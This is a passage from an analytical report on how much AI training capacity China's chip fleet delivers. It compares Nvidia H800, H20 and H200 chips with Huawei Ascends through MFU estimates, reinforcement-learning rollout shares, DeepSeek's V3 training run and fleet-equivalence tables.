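ChinaTalk goes further and says that slow or inconsistent links can make training unstable, because corrections arrive "late or out of step". This is wrong for ordinary synchronized training, in which the chips wait for all the corrections and then update the model together. In the example, the model receives the same update after 6 seconds as it would have after 4. Late corrections can cause problems in methods that let chips carry on with outdated parameters instead of waiting, but a developer has to choose such a method.

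Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, even after Huawei sent engineers to help. Epoch cites this as an example of Huawei's weak software rather than of slow links.

Cunningham estimates that one GB300, the version of the B300 that Nvidia sells in its large rack systems, has about five times the raw speed of an Ascend 950DT in the same number format but delivers eight to ten times as much training. If so, the Ascend converts its rated speed into training only about 50% to 60% as efficiently as the Nvidia chip. The estimate comes from a model rather than a measurement. For large Ascend runs, Cunningham takes an MFU of 30% from Huawei's report on a run with about 6,000 chips and assumes that 40% to 75% of the time is productive.

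McGuire's evidence suggests a smaller discount. DeepSeek found that the 910C performed 60% as well as Nvidia's H100, although its rated speed is about 80% of the H100's. That would mean discounting the 910C's rated speed by a quarter. McGuire doesn't say what task DeepSeek tested, so the figure may not apply to training.

### Scattered ownership

China's chips are divided among many companies, which probably reduces the largest possible training run more than any technical weakness does. This is in addition to the losses above, which would occur even if one company owned every chip.

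Blablová and Rahman calculated that the 400,000 Ascends Huawei hoped to make in 2025 could in theory perform 10²⁸ FLOPs a year. With an MFU of 30% and productive time of 70%, they would deliver 2.1 × 10²⁷. If half the chips served users and 20 developers shared the rest equally, each developer could do about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOPs in a three-month run. This is a little more than the 1.0 × 10²⁵ that Cunningham estimates for LongCat 2.0, and about half the 2.4 × 10²⁵ estimated for Kimi K3, a leading model from the Chinese developer Moonshot.

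In this example, low utilization and lost time reduce the total by a factor of about 5, while inference and shared ownership reduce it by a factor of 40. The example assumes an equal split, but the real division is uneven. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) tracked more than 1,000 Chinese data centers of all kinds across over 60 companies, but found that a single tenant leases a fifth of the national capacity.

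Some sites are also big enough for a very large training run. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to estimate that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has about 105,000 working 910Cs, along with 8,000 910Bs. At the same MFU and productive time, the 910Cs alone could perform 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOPs in 90 days, nearly six times the estimate for Kimi K3. But nobody has shown that an Ascend run of that size would reach those levels of MFU and productive time, and Cottier and Bye think the site probably serves many users.

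Large clusters may also be used for work other than training. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at another site in Inner Mongolia, but TechNode (2026) reports that the company intends to use them for inference and has no current plans to train on them.

ChinaTalk argues that Chinese companies would have to concentrate their chips more than any American developer does, which is hard when they compete fiercely. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) supports this, reporting that Chinese companies together held just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, less than any one of the five largest US cloud and internet companies. The figure leaves out smuggled chips and foreign chips that Chinese firms rent, so the true share is higher.

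### What the evidence would have to settle

Chinese developers' behavior fits the view that their domestic chips are worse for training than the ratings suggest. According to Blablová and Rahman, ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei's chips for inference and save their Nvidia chips for training. Practitioners at a Shanghai AI conference in 2026 told the Asia Society that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind. The society's report, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, adds that the most advanced training still relies largely on Blackwell-class hardware, which Chinese firms use through partners abroad.

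Chips can be usable even when developers prefer better ones. Meituan trained LongCat on Chinese chips, and ByteDance has pre-trained its Seed-OSS models on them, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips* (2026). But ChinaTalk's claim is about the next generation of leading models, and Cunningham places LongCat below today's leaders, so LongCat does not test that claim. It is much easier to defend the milder claim that such a fleet needs more chips and more time than its paper total implies.

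How large the discount should be depends on questions that evidence can answer:

1. Which number format do Chinese developers use for pre-training? The format argument has little force if most of them use BF16, and a great deal if they move to FP4.
2. How much MFU do H800 clusters lose? Because the H800 differs from the H100 only in its links, it is a cleaner test of the network argument than any Huawei chip.
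3. What MFU do Ascends reach, and does it fall as a run grows from thousands of chips to tens of thousands? Huang's argument needs it to hold up, while ChinaTalk expects extra chips to add less and less.
4. How much time do large runs on Chinese chips lose to faults? Cunningham's range of 40% to 75% for productive time changes the delivered throughput almost twofold.
5. How much of training now consists of generating text? If the share is large, H100-equivalents undervalue the H20, and the paper total could be too low for part of the work.
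6. How many chips can one developer put into a single run, and do they all have to be the same kind? Cunningham says that chips from different Chinese makers can't simply be combined in one tightly synchronized cluster, because their software, networks and number formats differ.

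## The case for judging each chip by the work it suits

Huang and ChinaTalk disagree about whether many weak chips can complete one very large training run. Other analysts think that question leaves out most of what developers do with their chips. Developers also test ideas in smaller runs, generate synthetic data (text one model writes to train another), evaluate their models, run reinforcement learning and serve users. Weak chips do some of this work nearly as well as strong ones. Giving them that work frees the strong chips for pre-training, so weak chips can add to training capacity without joining the largest run.

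*Ban the H20*, Somala's guest article for ChinaTalk, made an early version of this argument. It argued that many of China's claimed "10,000-GPU clusters" were really separate groups of chips in different places, poor for training leading models but adequate for inference. Using them for inference would free the better chips for developing models, so Somala wanted the US to ban sales of the H20. IFP called for the same ban, partly because developers had begun to use inference chips for synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

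### Why reinforcement learning is mostly generation

Reinforcement learning repeats four steps:

1. The model takes a batch of problems, say 256, and writes several answers to each. Each answer is a rollout. If the model is learning to work as an agent, a rollout is a whole sequence of actions, such as running code and reading the result.
2. A program or another model scores the rollouts.
3. The chips calculate how to change the parameters so that high-scoring rollouts become more likely.
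4. The chips that generate rollouts load the new parameters and start the next batch.

The first step usually takes longest, because the model writes one token at a time. An answer of 16,000 tokens takes 16,000 passes through the model, which at 20 milliseconds per pass is more than five minutes. In the third step, the chips can process all the answers' tokens together, as in pre-training.

Generation takes longer than training even though it needs less arithmetic, about two FLOPs per active parameter for each token versus six. *RollPacker* (2025) reports that rollouts took about 70% of each cycle and training took 21% to 23% for a 14-billion-parameter model on 32 H800s. The rollouts took about three times as long for a third of the arithmetic, so the chips calculated at roughly a tenth of the speed they reached in training.

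Some of the lost time is spent waiting. In the simplest method, the update can't begin until every rollout finishes, and a few rollouts are much longer than the rest. In tests for *ROSE* (2026), three-quarters of the rollouts finished within the first 30% of the time. *BatchGen* (2026) describes DeepSeek-R1 generating 256 rollouts at a time on 16 H20s. For 30% to 80% of the rollout time, eight or fewer rollouts were still running and most of the chips had little to do.

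The measured rollout share ranges from about half of the time to more than nine-tenths, and it rises with longer answers. With answers of up to 16,000 tokens, *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 84% for a coding model and 91% for a math model. At 32,000 tokens or more, the share passed 95%. *ROSE* reports over 70%, *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) 70% to 80%, and *BatchGen* 60% to 80%.

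Two studies found lower shares for generation. Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *RollArt*, measured 54% for an agent that fixes software, partly because setting up the software for it to work on took 15% of the time. Gholipour et al. (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, measured 49%, or 58% after they lengthened the answers. They took their prompt and answer lengths from ordinary requests to a Microsoft cloud service, which may explain the low figures. Most of these tests used models much smaller than the leading ones, but the results make it likely that generation takes at least half the chip time in reinforcement learning.

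### Splitting the work between chips

The chips that generate rollouts don't have to match the chips that update the model, or even one another. Each group of rollout chips holds its own copy of the model and works independently, so each group can use a different kind of chip, as *RLBoost* (2025) points out. The rollout chips and the training chips exchange only finished rollouts and new parameters. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *StreamRL* that this traffic is light enough for the two to be in separate data centers.

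Placing chips far apart does slow training. In *AReaL-Hex*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) joined H800s and H20s by a link of only 1.5 gigabytes per second, and copying the new parameters took 13.5% of the training time, compared with 1.9% in a cluster of H800s alone.

For the same rent, the mixed cluster still trained 1.31 to 1.50 times as fast as H800s alone. The H20s generated outputs and the H800s updated the model.

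An H800 cost $5.28 an hour and an H20 cost $1.85, so the results per dollar can be converted to results per chip. The H20 generated 2.7 times as many tokens per dollar, so each H20 generated about 95% as many tokens as an H800 in the same time. In training, the H800 did 3.1 times as much work per dollar, so each H20 did about 11% as much as an H800. The 95% figure is probably too high for most H800s, because Yan and colleagues list theirs with a memory bandwidth of 2 terabytes per second instead of the usual 3.35.

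Gao and colleagues found a lower value for the H20. On math problems, six H20s took 49% to 79% as long as two H800s, which makes one H20 worth 0.42 to 0.68 of an H800. On a game that takes 20 to 100 turns, the two H800s were faster, taking as little as 53% of the H20s' time, which makes one H20 worth as little as 0.18 of an H800. After each turn the model has to read a longer history, and reading, unlike writing, takes a lot of arithmetic.

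This weakens the case for using H20s to train agents, but a developer can choose which tasks to give them. When Gao and colleagues sent each task to the chip that suited it, a mix of 64 H800s and 24 H20s ran 1.12 to 1.37 times as fast as a similarly priced set of 72 H800s. *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (2026) divides the work more finely, giving a few long rollouts to chips with fast memory and large batches of short ones to cheaper chips.

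Alibaba used *RollArt* for a week on more than 3,000 chips to train a large model for its coding product. Five chips generated rollouts for every one that updated the model, but the updating chips still spent up to 62% of a cycle waiting for rollouts.

Extra chips for generation bring limited gains within one run. *Fast LLM Post-training* reports that doubling the number of generation chips made training only 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast, since the longest answer still has to finish. *What Broke & Why* (2026) puts the saving from separating generation and updating at 25% to 50%, and rejects the common claim that this speeds up training three to five times. If the two jobs each take an hour, doing both at once can at best halve the total time. If generation takes four hours and updating takes one, the overlap saves only one hour in five. A developer with many weak chips may therefore do better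 to start several runs than to put all the chips into one.

### How small the final run is

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how much of three companies' research computing budgets went to the final training runs of released models. The share was 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024 and, in later periods, 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, both Chinese developers. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Cunningham likewise thinks the final run may use a fifth or less of a development program's computing.

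These shares are uncertain. One video model accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost, and without it the company's share falls to about 12%. The figures also measure spending rather than arithmetic. Experiments usually waste more chip time than final runs do, so the final run's share of the arithmetic is probably higher. But Denain and Wu include post-training in the final run, so pre-training alone would have a smaller share.

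Not all of the other 77% to 90% is suitable for weak chips. Many experiments are small pre-training runs, which need fast arithmetic but not a huge cluster. Cunningham suggests giving experiments, evaluations and fine-tuning to chips from smaller Chinese makers, which would keep the large Ascend clusters free for the main run.

Post-training alone can also improve a model a great deal. In July 2026 DeepSeek updated its V4 Flash model without changing the architecture or size. The company says the extra post-training put the model well ahead of a preview of the larger V4 Pro on several coding and agent benchmarks.

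### DeepSeek's Huawei chips

A transcript of a private meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors leaked in July 2026. Liang reportedly said that Huawei had allocated DeepSeek about 16,000 chips, and that these were equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series (Blackwell) chips. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* identifies the Huawei chips as Ascend 950s and adds that "bigger internet companies" got more.

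Cunningham compared Huawei's chips with Nvidia's GB300 and found that the ratio between them varies with the type of work. The last column applies these ratios to DeepSeek's allocation.

| Work | Ascends per GB300 | GB300s equal to 16,000 Ascends |
|---|---|---|
| Holding and moving data in memory | about 2 | about 8,000 |
| Inference | 3 to 5 | 3,200 to 5,300 |
| Frontier training | 8 to 10 | 1,600 to 2,000 |

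Liang's four-to-one ratio is reasonable for inference, but applying it to training would overstate the chips' value by at least a factor of two. Both the inference and training ratios come mainly from a model of the hardware. In that model, an Ascend 950DT uses about as much energy per generated token as a GB300, so it also avoids most of the extra power use of Huawei's older chips.

A fleet of 16,000 Ascends could do a lot of DeepSeek's routine work. Cunningham estimates that it could process 11 to 17 trillion input and output tokens a day if most requests went to V4 Flash. DeepSeek's paying customers use perhaps 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day, so the fleet could serve them and still have some capacity for rollouts, though V4 Pro would use up that capacity much faster. Accounts differ on which chips trained V4, but Cunningham thinks DeepSeek still reserves Nvidia chips for its most important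 runs.

This shift had partly happened by December 2026. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that Ascend 950s were handling substantial live traffic for the newer V4.1 Flash. Over a two-hour period, requests averaged about 98,000 tokens. The typical user waited 277 milliseconds for the first token and then received about 138 tokens a second.

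The short wait is weaker evidence of the chips' computing speed than it seems. 科技日报's *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, adds that 97.2% of the input came from a cache of earlier results, so the chips had to process only about 2,800 new tokens per request. The output speed is better evidence that Ascends can serve a leading Chinese model well. In the same report, Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at the Chinese institute CCID, said that moving more inference to domestic chips could free some high-end chips for developing the next frontier models.

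DeepSeek's plan to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs for inference would take the same approach much further. By Cunningham's estimates for the 950DT, they would equal about 48,000 to 55,000 GB300s for inference but only 16,000 to 20,000 for training. But the plan is uncertain. TechNode notes that the schedule depends on how many chips Huawei can make. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* reports that the site may not begin partial operation until late 2027 or early 2028, and that DeepSeek hasn't confirmed the plan.

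### A lab with 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s

Suppose a lab owns 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s, and that an H20 can do 95% as much text generation as an H800 but only 11% as much training, as the prices from Yan and colleagues imply. The lab could ignore the difference and split each kind of chip evenly between the two tasks. Or it could generate the same amount of text with H20s alone and keep every H800 for training.

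| | Half of each kind on each job | H20s generate, H800s train |
|---|---|---|
| H800s generating | 5,000 | 0 |
| H20s generating | 15,000 | 20,300 |
| Total generation, in H800s | 19,250 | 19,250 |
| H800s training | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| H20s training | 15,000 | 9,700 |
| Total training, in H800s | 6,650 | 11,100 |

The division raises total training throughput by two-thirds without reducing generation. It also doubles the number of H800s available for one run. At 35% MFU and 90% productive time, the largest run the H800s could complete in 90 days would grow from 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs to 2.4 × 10²⁵, which is Cunningham's estimate for Kimi K3.

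To do this, the lab moves about 5,300 H20s from training to generation. Their combined peak computing speed equals that of 800 H100s, but moving them frees 5,000 H800s for training.

The result depends on how well an H20 generates text compared with an H800. If an H20 is worth half an H800, which is within the range that Gao and colleagues found for math, training throughput rises by 59%. If it is worth only 0.18 of an H800, as in their long game, all 30,000 H20s together can't produce the original amount of text, so the lab has to keep 2,300 H800s generating, and training throughput rises by 16%.

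### Where the gain stops

The H20s helped because half of the H800s had been generating text. If all 10,000 H800s had already been pre-training, the H20s would have freed none of them. The H20s could still serve more users or improve the model through reinforcement learning, but they wouldn't make the pre-training run larger. An extra H20 is therefore worth up to 0.95 of an H800 while there are still H800s generating text that it can replace, and 0.11 after that.

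Some Chinese companies have probably made much of this gain already. ByteDance and Tencent planned to save their Nvidia chips for training, so adding another two-thirds to their current output for better use of chips would be a mistake.

The freed chips also have to be in one place, because pre-training needs one large cluster of matching chips with fast links. Freeing 500 H800s at each of ten sites would give the lab ten small clusters. Ownership creates a similar problem, since Tencent's H20s can't free up another company's H800s unless that company rents the H20s.

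DeepSeek would face the same limit. If it uses its 160,000 Ascends only for inference, it can free the Nvidia chips that now serve its users, but its largest pre-training run will still be limited by how many Nvidia chips the company can gather in one cluster.

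## How much training H800s and H20s deliver

How much pre-training an Nvidia cluster in China can do depends heavily on whether it uses H800s or H20s. DeepSeek has published enough about one H800 run to calculate how much compute each chip delivered. There is much less evidence on the H20.

### What the H800 lost

The H800's weakness is NVLink, the link that joins the eight chips in a machine. Nvidia cut its speed from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second, counting both directions. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, add that Nvidia also reduced the chip's speed in FP64, a 64-bit format that matters for scientific simulation but hardly for AI. The cuts did not affect the chip's BF16 and FP8 speeds or the slower network between machines. DeepSeek gave every chip its own 50-gigabyte-per-second connection to that network over InfiniBand, a standard type of link between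 servers.

Slower NVLink hurts most in tensor parallelism, which splits every layer of a model across the chips in a machine. The chips exchange results about four times per layer, and they often can't continue until the exchange finishes. If a standard layer that is 8,192 numbers wide and has about 800 million parameters is split over eight chips, each chip does about 600 million FLOPs and sends about 115 kilobytes per token. At rated speed, an H800 and an H100 both need 0.61 microseconds for the arithmetic, but the exchange takes 0.57 microseconds on the H800 and 0.25 on the H100. If neither chip can overlap the arithmetic with the exchange, the H800 does about 27% less training than the H100 in the same time.

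Chips calculate more slowly in practice than their ratings suggest, so the exchange takes up a smaller share of the time and the gap between the two chips shrinks. For a model this wide, a quarter is therefore a reasonable upper limit on the loss from slower links if a developer does nothing to reduce it, and DeepSeek did a great deal.

### How DeepSeek worked around the slow links

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s without tensor parallelism. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek placed whole experts on different chips and sent the tokens to them, rather than splitting individual experts. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes spreading each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight machines. Each token uses eight of the 256 experts in a layer, plus one more that all tokens share.

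This creates a lot of traffic between machines. If a token's eight experts were in eight different machines, its chip would have to send eight copies over InfiniBand, which is much slower than even the reduced NVLink. DeepSeek therefore limited each token to experts in at most four machines. The chip sends one copy to each machine, and a chip there passes it on over NVLink to the right experts. This halves the worst-case InfiniBand traffic.

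Spreading a token's eight experts over four machines also leaves the H800's NVLink with capacity to spare. The technical report gives NVLink's usable speed as 160 gigabytes per second, 3.2 times InfiniBand's 50. In the time a token takes to arrive over InfiniBand, a machine can pass it to an average of 3.2 experts over NVLink, and V3 needs an average of only two. InfiniBand was therefore probably the main bottleneck, and an H100 cluster with the same network would have had the same problem.

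Even with these limits, communication took about as long as arithmetic, so doing one after the other would have halved the training speed. DeepSeek developed a scheduling method called DualPipe that works on two batches of text at once, one moving forward through the model and one moving backward. While tokens from one batch travel between chips, the chips do arithmetic for the other. According to the technical report, nearly all the communication between experts then happens during arithmetic and adds little to the training time.

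The chips were still idle for part of each training step. DeepSeek split the model's layers into 16 consecutive groups on different chips, so each chip had to wait at the start and end of a step while other groups worked. Zhao and colleagues report that this wait took 2.1 seconds of a 19.9-second step.

Hidden communication still uses processor units that could otherwise do arithmetic. DeepSeek used up to 20 of the H800's 132 units, or 15%, to send, receive and forward tokens. Zhao and colleagues want future chips to have separate hardware for this work.

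### What each H800 delivered

The technical report gives everything needed to estimate the speed of the run. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens and used 2.664 million H800-hours, or 9.59 × 10⁹ chip-seconds. By the six-FLOP rule, the arithmetic came to:

*6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) = 3.29 × 10²⁴ FLOPs*

Dividing this by the chip-seconds gives 343 trillion FLOP/s per chip, an MFU of 35% against the H800's BF16 rating.

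Zhao and colleagues report a higher speed, 385 trillion FLOP/s, and an MFU of 39%. The difference arises because they count about 250 billion FLOPs per token for training V3, while the six-FLOP rule gives 222 billion because it omits most of the arithmetic for attention. Using 250 billion in the calculation above gives 386 trillion FLOP/s, which agrees with their result.

They also give an MFU of 44% for the same run, but that figure counts attention between each token and the ones after it, which the model doesn't use. Anyone comparing V3 with another run has to check which of the three methods the other developer used, or they could mistake a difference in how MFU was calculated for a difference between chips.

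All three figures probably leave out lost time. DeepSeek says each trillion tokens took 180,000 chip-hours. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens would take exactly 2.664 million chip-hours, which is the total it gives. The total therefore looks as if it was calculated from the normal running speed rather than recorded from every hour the cluster was in use. At that speed, the run would take 54 days. If 90% of the time was productive, each chip averaged about 309 trillion FLOP/s over the whole run.

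DeepSeek also sped up training by using FP8 for most of the large matrix multiplications. Measured against the H800's FP8 rating, the MFU is only 17%. FP8 didn't double the speed of the whole run, partly because DeepSeek kept attention and several other sensitive operations in higher precision. The H800 also adds up FP8 results imprecisely, so DeepSeek regularly had to move partial sums to parts of the chip that add more accurately.

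A developer who trained a similar model entirely in BF16 would probably get less than 343 trillion FLOP/s from an H800. Most developers would also struggle to match DeepSeek's software, which was written in-house and tuned down to individual chip instructions. So although the H800 has reached an MFU of 35%, that figure may not be typical.

It also doesn't show how much the export rules slowed DeepSeek's training, since measuring that would require training the same model on H100s. The traffic calculation suggests the slowdown was small. But DeepSeek had to choose a model design that suited its network, and part of the loss may come from having ruled out other designs.

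### The H20's limits

The H20 has the opposite problem, with fast links and memory but low arithmetic speed. A "roofline" calculation shows how this affects different tasks. The highest speed a chip can reach on a task is the lower of its rated speed and its memory bandwidth times the task's arithmetic intensity.

An H20 can do 148 trillion FLOP/s in BF16 and read 4 trillion bytes per second, so a task needs to do only 37 FLOPs per byte read to keep the chip's arithmetic units busy. On an H800, as on an H100, it needs to do about 295.

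Training consists mostly of large matrix multiplications, whose intensity far exceeds both thresholds. Multiplying two 8,192-by-8,192 matrices takes 1.1 trillion FLOPs. If the chip moves each number only once, it transfers about 400 million bytes, which gives an intensity of 2,731 FLOPs per byte. An H20 takes 7.4 milliseconds for the arithmetic and 0.1 milliseconds for the memory transfers. An H800 takes 1.1 milliseconds for the arithmetic and 0.12 milliseconds for the transfers. Because the arithmetic takes far longer than the transfers on both chips, the H20's faster memory doesn't help, and it takes 6.7 times as long as the H800.

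Text generation starts at about 1 FLOP per byte for one user, where faster memory gives the H20 a small lead, and each extra user in the batch adds about 1 more:

| Task | FLOPs per byte | H20 limit, trillion FLOP/s | H800 limit, trillion FLOP/s | H20 speed relative to H800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating text for 1 user | 1 | 4 | 3.4 | 1.19 |
| Generating text for 32 users | 32 | 128 | 107 | 1.19 |
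| Generating text for 128 users | 128 | 148 | 429 | 0.35 |
| Large matrix multiplication | 2,731 | 148 | 989 | 0.15 |

The H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at 37 users, and the H800 overtakes it at about 44. These figures leave out the memory traffic from each user's conversation, so in practice the H20 may stay ahead beyond 44 users.

### Why a high MFU can still be slow

The H20 is easier to keep busy than the H800 because its arithmetic is slower. In the tensor parallelism example, an H20 would need 4.1 microseconds for the arithmetic and 0.25 for the exchange. Even without overlapping the two, it would spend 94% of its time calculating, compared with 52% for the H800. Other losses would lower the MFU of both chips, but the H20 should still be able to reach a higher MFU than the H800.

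Even with an MFU of 60%, an H20 would deliver 89 trillion FLOP/s in BF16, about a quarter of what DeepSeek got from each H800 with an MFU of 35%. MFU measures how well developers use the chip they have, so a higher MFU doesn't by itself mean that a chip trains faster.

### Training runs on H20s

The best-known model that may have been trained on H20s is Hunyuan-Large, which the Chinese company Tencent released in November 2024. It has 52 billion active parameters, and Tencent trained it on 7 trillion tokens. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) concluded in *Whack-a-Chip* that Tencent had used H20s. They presented this as evidence that better software can defeat export controls on hardware.

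Tencent's published code rules out many chips but doesn't distinguish an H20 from an A100 or H800. The code uses a communication library that works only with Nvidia chips, and it trains in BF16, which Nvidia chips older than the A100's generation don't support. It also lets chips in different machines read each other's memory directly, a feature that Nvidia reserves for data center chips. The identification of the H20 rests on a statement in the project's README file, the introductory document that accompanies the code.

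The README statement is good evidence that Tencent used H20s for part of the work. But IFP notes that the accompanying instructions cover only fine-tuning, a much smaller job than pre-training. The pre-training section of Tencent's paper, *Hunyuan-Large* (2024), doesn't name any chips. Tencent plausibly pre-trained the model on H20s, but this isn't certain.

Even if it did, the run is weak evidence of the H20's efficiency unless we know how many chips it used and how long it took. IFP calculated that training Hunyuan-Large on about 2,700 H20s, the most that US rules on supercomputers would allow in one cluster, would take four to nine months, depending on MFU. The longer figure is more realistic because the shorter one assumes an MFU of 90%.

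IFP used a total of 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, which matches a formula in Tencent's paper that counts about 9.6 FLOPs per active parameter per token. The six-FLOP rule gives 2.2 × 10²⁴. At that lower total, 2,700 H20s would need a little over five months at 40% MFU, and 10,000 would need 34 days at 50% MFU. A company with enough H20s could therefore have trained Hunyuan-Large without an unusual advance in software.

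Gupta and colleagues credit software too much, partly because they say the H20 has three-quarters of the H100's performance, when it has only 15% in BF16 arithmetic. Mixture-of-experts models and better software reduce the computing a developer needs, but they help developers with H100s too.

In the reinforcement learning tests by Yan and colleagues, an H20 did about 11% as much training as an H800, so it took about 8.9 H20s to match one H800. They list their H800s at 756 trillion FLOP/s, below the usual 989. Based on the ratings alone, 5.1 H20s would match one H800, but they confirm that five were not enough.

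This means the H20s' MFU was only about 57% of the H800s', the opposite of what the roofline and link speeds would suggest. Yan and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of spreading training over many H20s. Their network carried only 5 gigabytes per second between machines, whereas each of DeepSeek's machines had eight InfiniBand links of 50 gigabytes per second. Slow connections would be especially bad for H20s, because it takes more H20 machines to match a given number of H800s.

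The network may not explain the whole difference, though. The ratio was almost the same for models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and a network bottleneck would probably affect some sizes more than others. All three models are also much smaller than V3. The result is a reason not to assume that H20s will reach a high MFU, but it's weak evidence of how they would perform in a large pre-training run with a good network.

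The H20's large memory helps with reinforcement learning on extremely long texts. In *LongStraw*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) used 32 H20s to complete a full training step for the large model GLM-5.2 at a length of about 2 million tokens. The step included generating two answers, scoring them and updating the model. In another test, eight H20s handled 4.5 million tokens with a 27-billion-parameter model. That test used 84 gigabytes of memory per chip, which fits on an H20 but not on an 80-gigabyte H800.

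However, Zhou and colleagues updated only a small set of added parameters rather than the whole model. They also saved memory by skipping part of the calculation of how each parameter should change. Their system let the job run on a few chips but did not make those chips calculate faster. The result is useful evidence for long-text post-training but has little bearing on pre-training.

### Replacing 10,000 H800s

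At the speed DeepSeek achieved, 10,000 H800s would deliver 3.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s if no time were lost. The number of H20s needed to match them depends on the efficiency the H20s reach. The power figures assume a maximum of 400 watts per H20 and exclude the power used by the rest of each machine.

| H20 performance | Trillion FLOP/s per H20 | H20s needed | Power for the chips, MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8, with an MFU of 40% against the FP8 rating | 118 | 29,000 | 12 |
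| BF16, with an MFU of 60% | 89 | 39,000 | 15 |
| BF16, with an MFU of 50% | 74 | 46,000 | 19 |
| Same share of rated speed as DeepSeek's H800s | 51 | 67,000 | 27 |
| Ratio measured by Yan and colleagues | 39 | 89,000 | 36 |

For comparison, the 10,000 H800s would draw about 7 megawatts at 700 watts each. The top row is optimistic, since DeepSeek reached only 17% of its chips' FP8 rating. The bottom row may be too pessimistic for a cluster with a good network. The ratio of the rated speeds, 6.7 H20s per H800, is a reasonable working figure and gives the 67,000 in the fourth row. Fewer H20s would be enough if they reach the high MFU their specifications suggest.

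Connecting the H20s would be a bigger problem than powering them. DeepSeek's network design can join up to 16,384 chips with two layers of switches, which is enough for 10,000 H800s. A larger cluster needs a third layer, and Zhao and colleagues estimate that this raises the network's cost from about $4,400 to $7,500 per chip. The network would cost about $345 million for 46,000 H20s, compared with $44 million for 10,000 H800s. A developer could save some of this money by giving each H20 a slower connection, since H20s compute more slowly. The three-layer network in their comparison supports at most 65,536 chips, so the two least efficient cases in the table would need a different design.

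More chips also mean more faults. If an H20 fails as often as an H800, 46,000 of them will have 4.6 times as many faults as 10,000 H800s. If the H800 cluster loses an hour to a fault every ten hours, as in the earlier example, the H20 cluster would have a fault every 2.2 hours and be productive 54% of the time, compared with 90% for the H800s. Saving the model every ten minutes instead of every hour would raise that to about 73%, if saving took no time and each restart still took half an hour. Making up the remaining difference would take about 11,000 more H20s, not counting the effect of the faults they would add.

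### What H200s would add

The H200 combines the H800's rated speed with full-speed links, so it avoids the main weaknesses of both the H800 and the H20. A developer should be able to get at least as much training from each H200 as DeepSeek got from an H800, with less work on the software. Based on rated speed, 10,000 H200s would do as much pre-training as 67,000 H20s.

The Trump administration's decision to allow H200 sales could therefore matter a great deal for China's training capacity, but it may not lead to deliveries, because licenses can come with conditions and buyers can cancel orders. Estimates of the fleet should include only those H200s that evidence shows Chinese buyers have received.

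### Measuring the H20's training value

The best evidence on the H20 would be a report on a large pre-training run that gives the active parameters, tokens, chip-hours and number format, as DeepSeek's report on V3 does. It would also need to give the time lost to faults, which DeepSeek's report leaves out. Training the same model on 1,000 and then 10,000 H20s would show whether the scaling problems that Yan and colleagues found persist on a better network.

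Tencent may already know how many H20s it takes to match an H800 in training. If it pre-trained Hunyuan-Large on H20s, the number of chip-hours it used would be enough for a good estimate. About 8 million H20-hours would imply an MFU of 50%, so 4.6 H20s would match one of DeepSeek's H800s. About 16 million would mean it takes nearly nine H20s to match one.

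## How much of their rated speed Ascend chips deliver

Published MFU figures for Huawei's Ascend chips run from under 12% to over 52%. Much of that range reflects the kind of model and how much work engineers put into the software, but some comes from different ways of calculating MFU.

The Pangu team, which builds Huawei's language models, described its largest training runs in *Pangu Ultra* (2025) and *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025). The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute reported on a DeepSeek model in *SLAI T-Rex* (2026). In *ForgeTrain* (2026), He, Chen and colleagues trained the same small model on Ascend and Nvidia chips.

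| Model | Chips | Baseline MFU, % | MFU after tuning, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra, 135 billion parameters, dense | 8,192 Ascends, probably 910Bs | about 43 | over 52 |
| Pangu Ultra MoE, 718 billion parameters | about 4,000, later about 6,000 910Bs | 18.9 | 30.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 1.6 trillion parameters | 910Cs in Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 | 11.67 | 34.22 |
| MiniCPM5, 1 billion parameters | 2 Ascend 910s | 40.2 | 46.4 |
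| MiniCPM5, 1 billion parameters | 32 Ascend 910s | 33.6 | 37.0 |

### A dense model on 8,192 chips

Pangu Ultra is a dense model, so it uses all 135 billion of its parameters for every token. Huawei trained it on machines with eight chips each. The links between machines carried 25 gigabytes per second, half as much as the links DeepSeek used for its H800s.

Much of the tuning went into keeping chips from waiting for one another. Huawei ran 128 copies of the model and spread each copy over 64 chips, with eight chips sharing each of eight consecutive groups of layers. As in DeepSeek's run, each chip has to wait at the start and end of a training step while other groups work. With *p* groups and *n* batches of text per step, the chips are idle for this share of the time:

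*(p − 1) / (p − 1 + n)*

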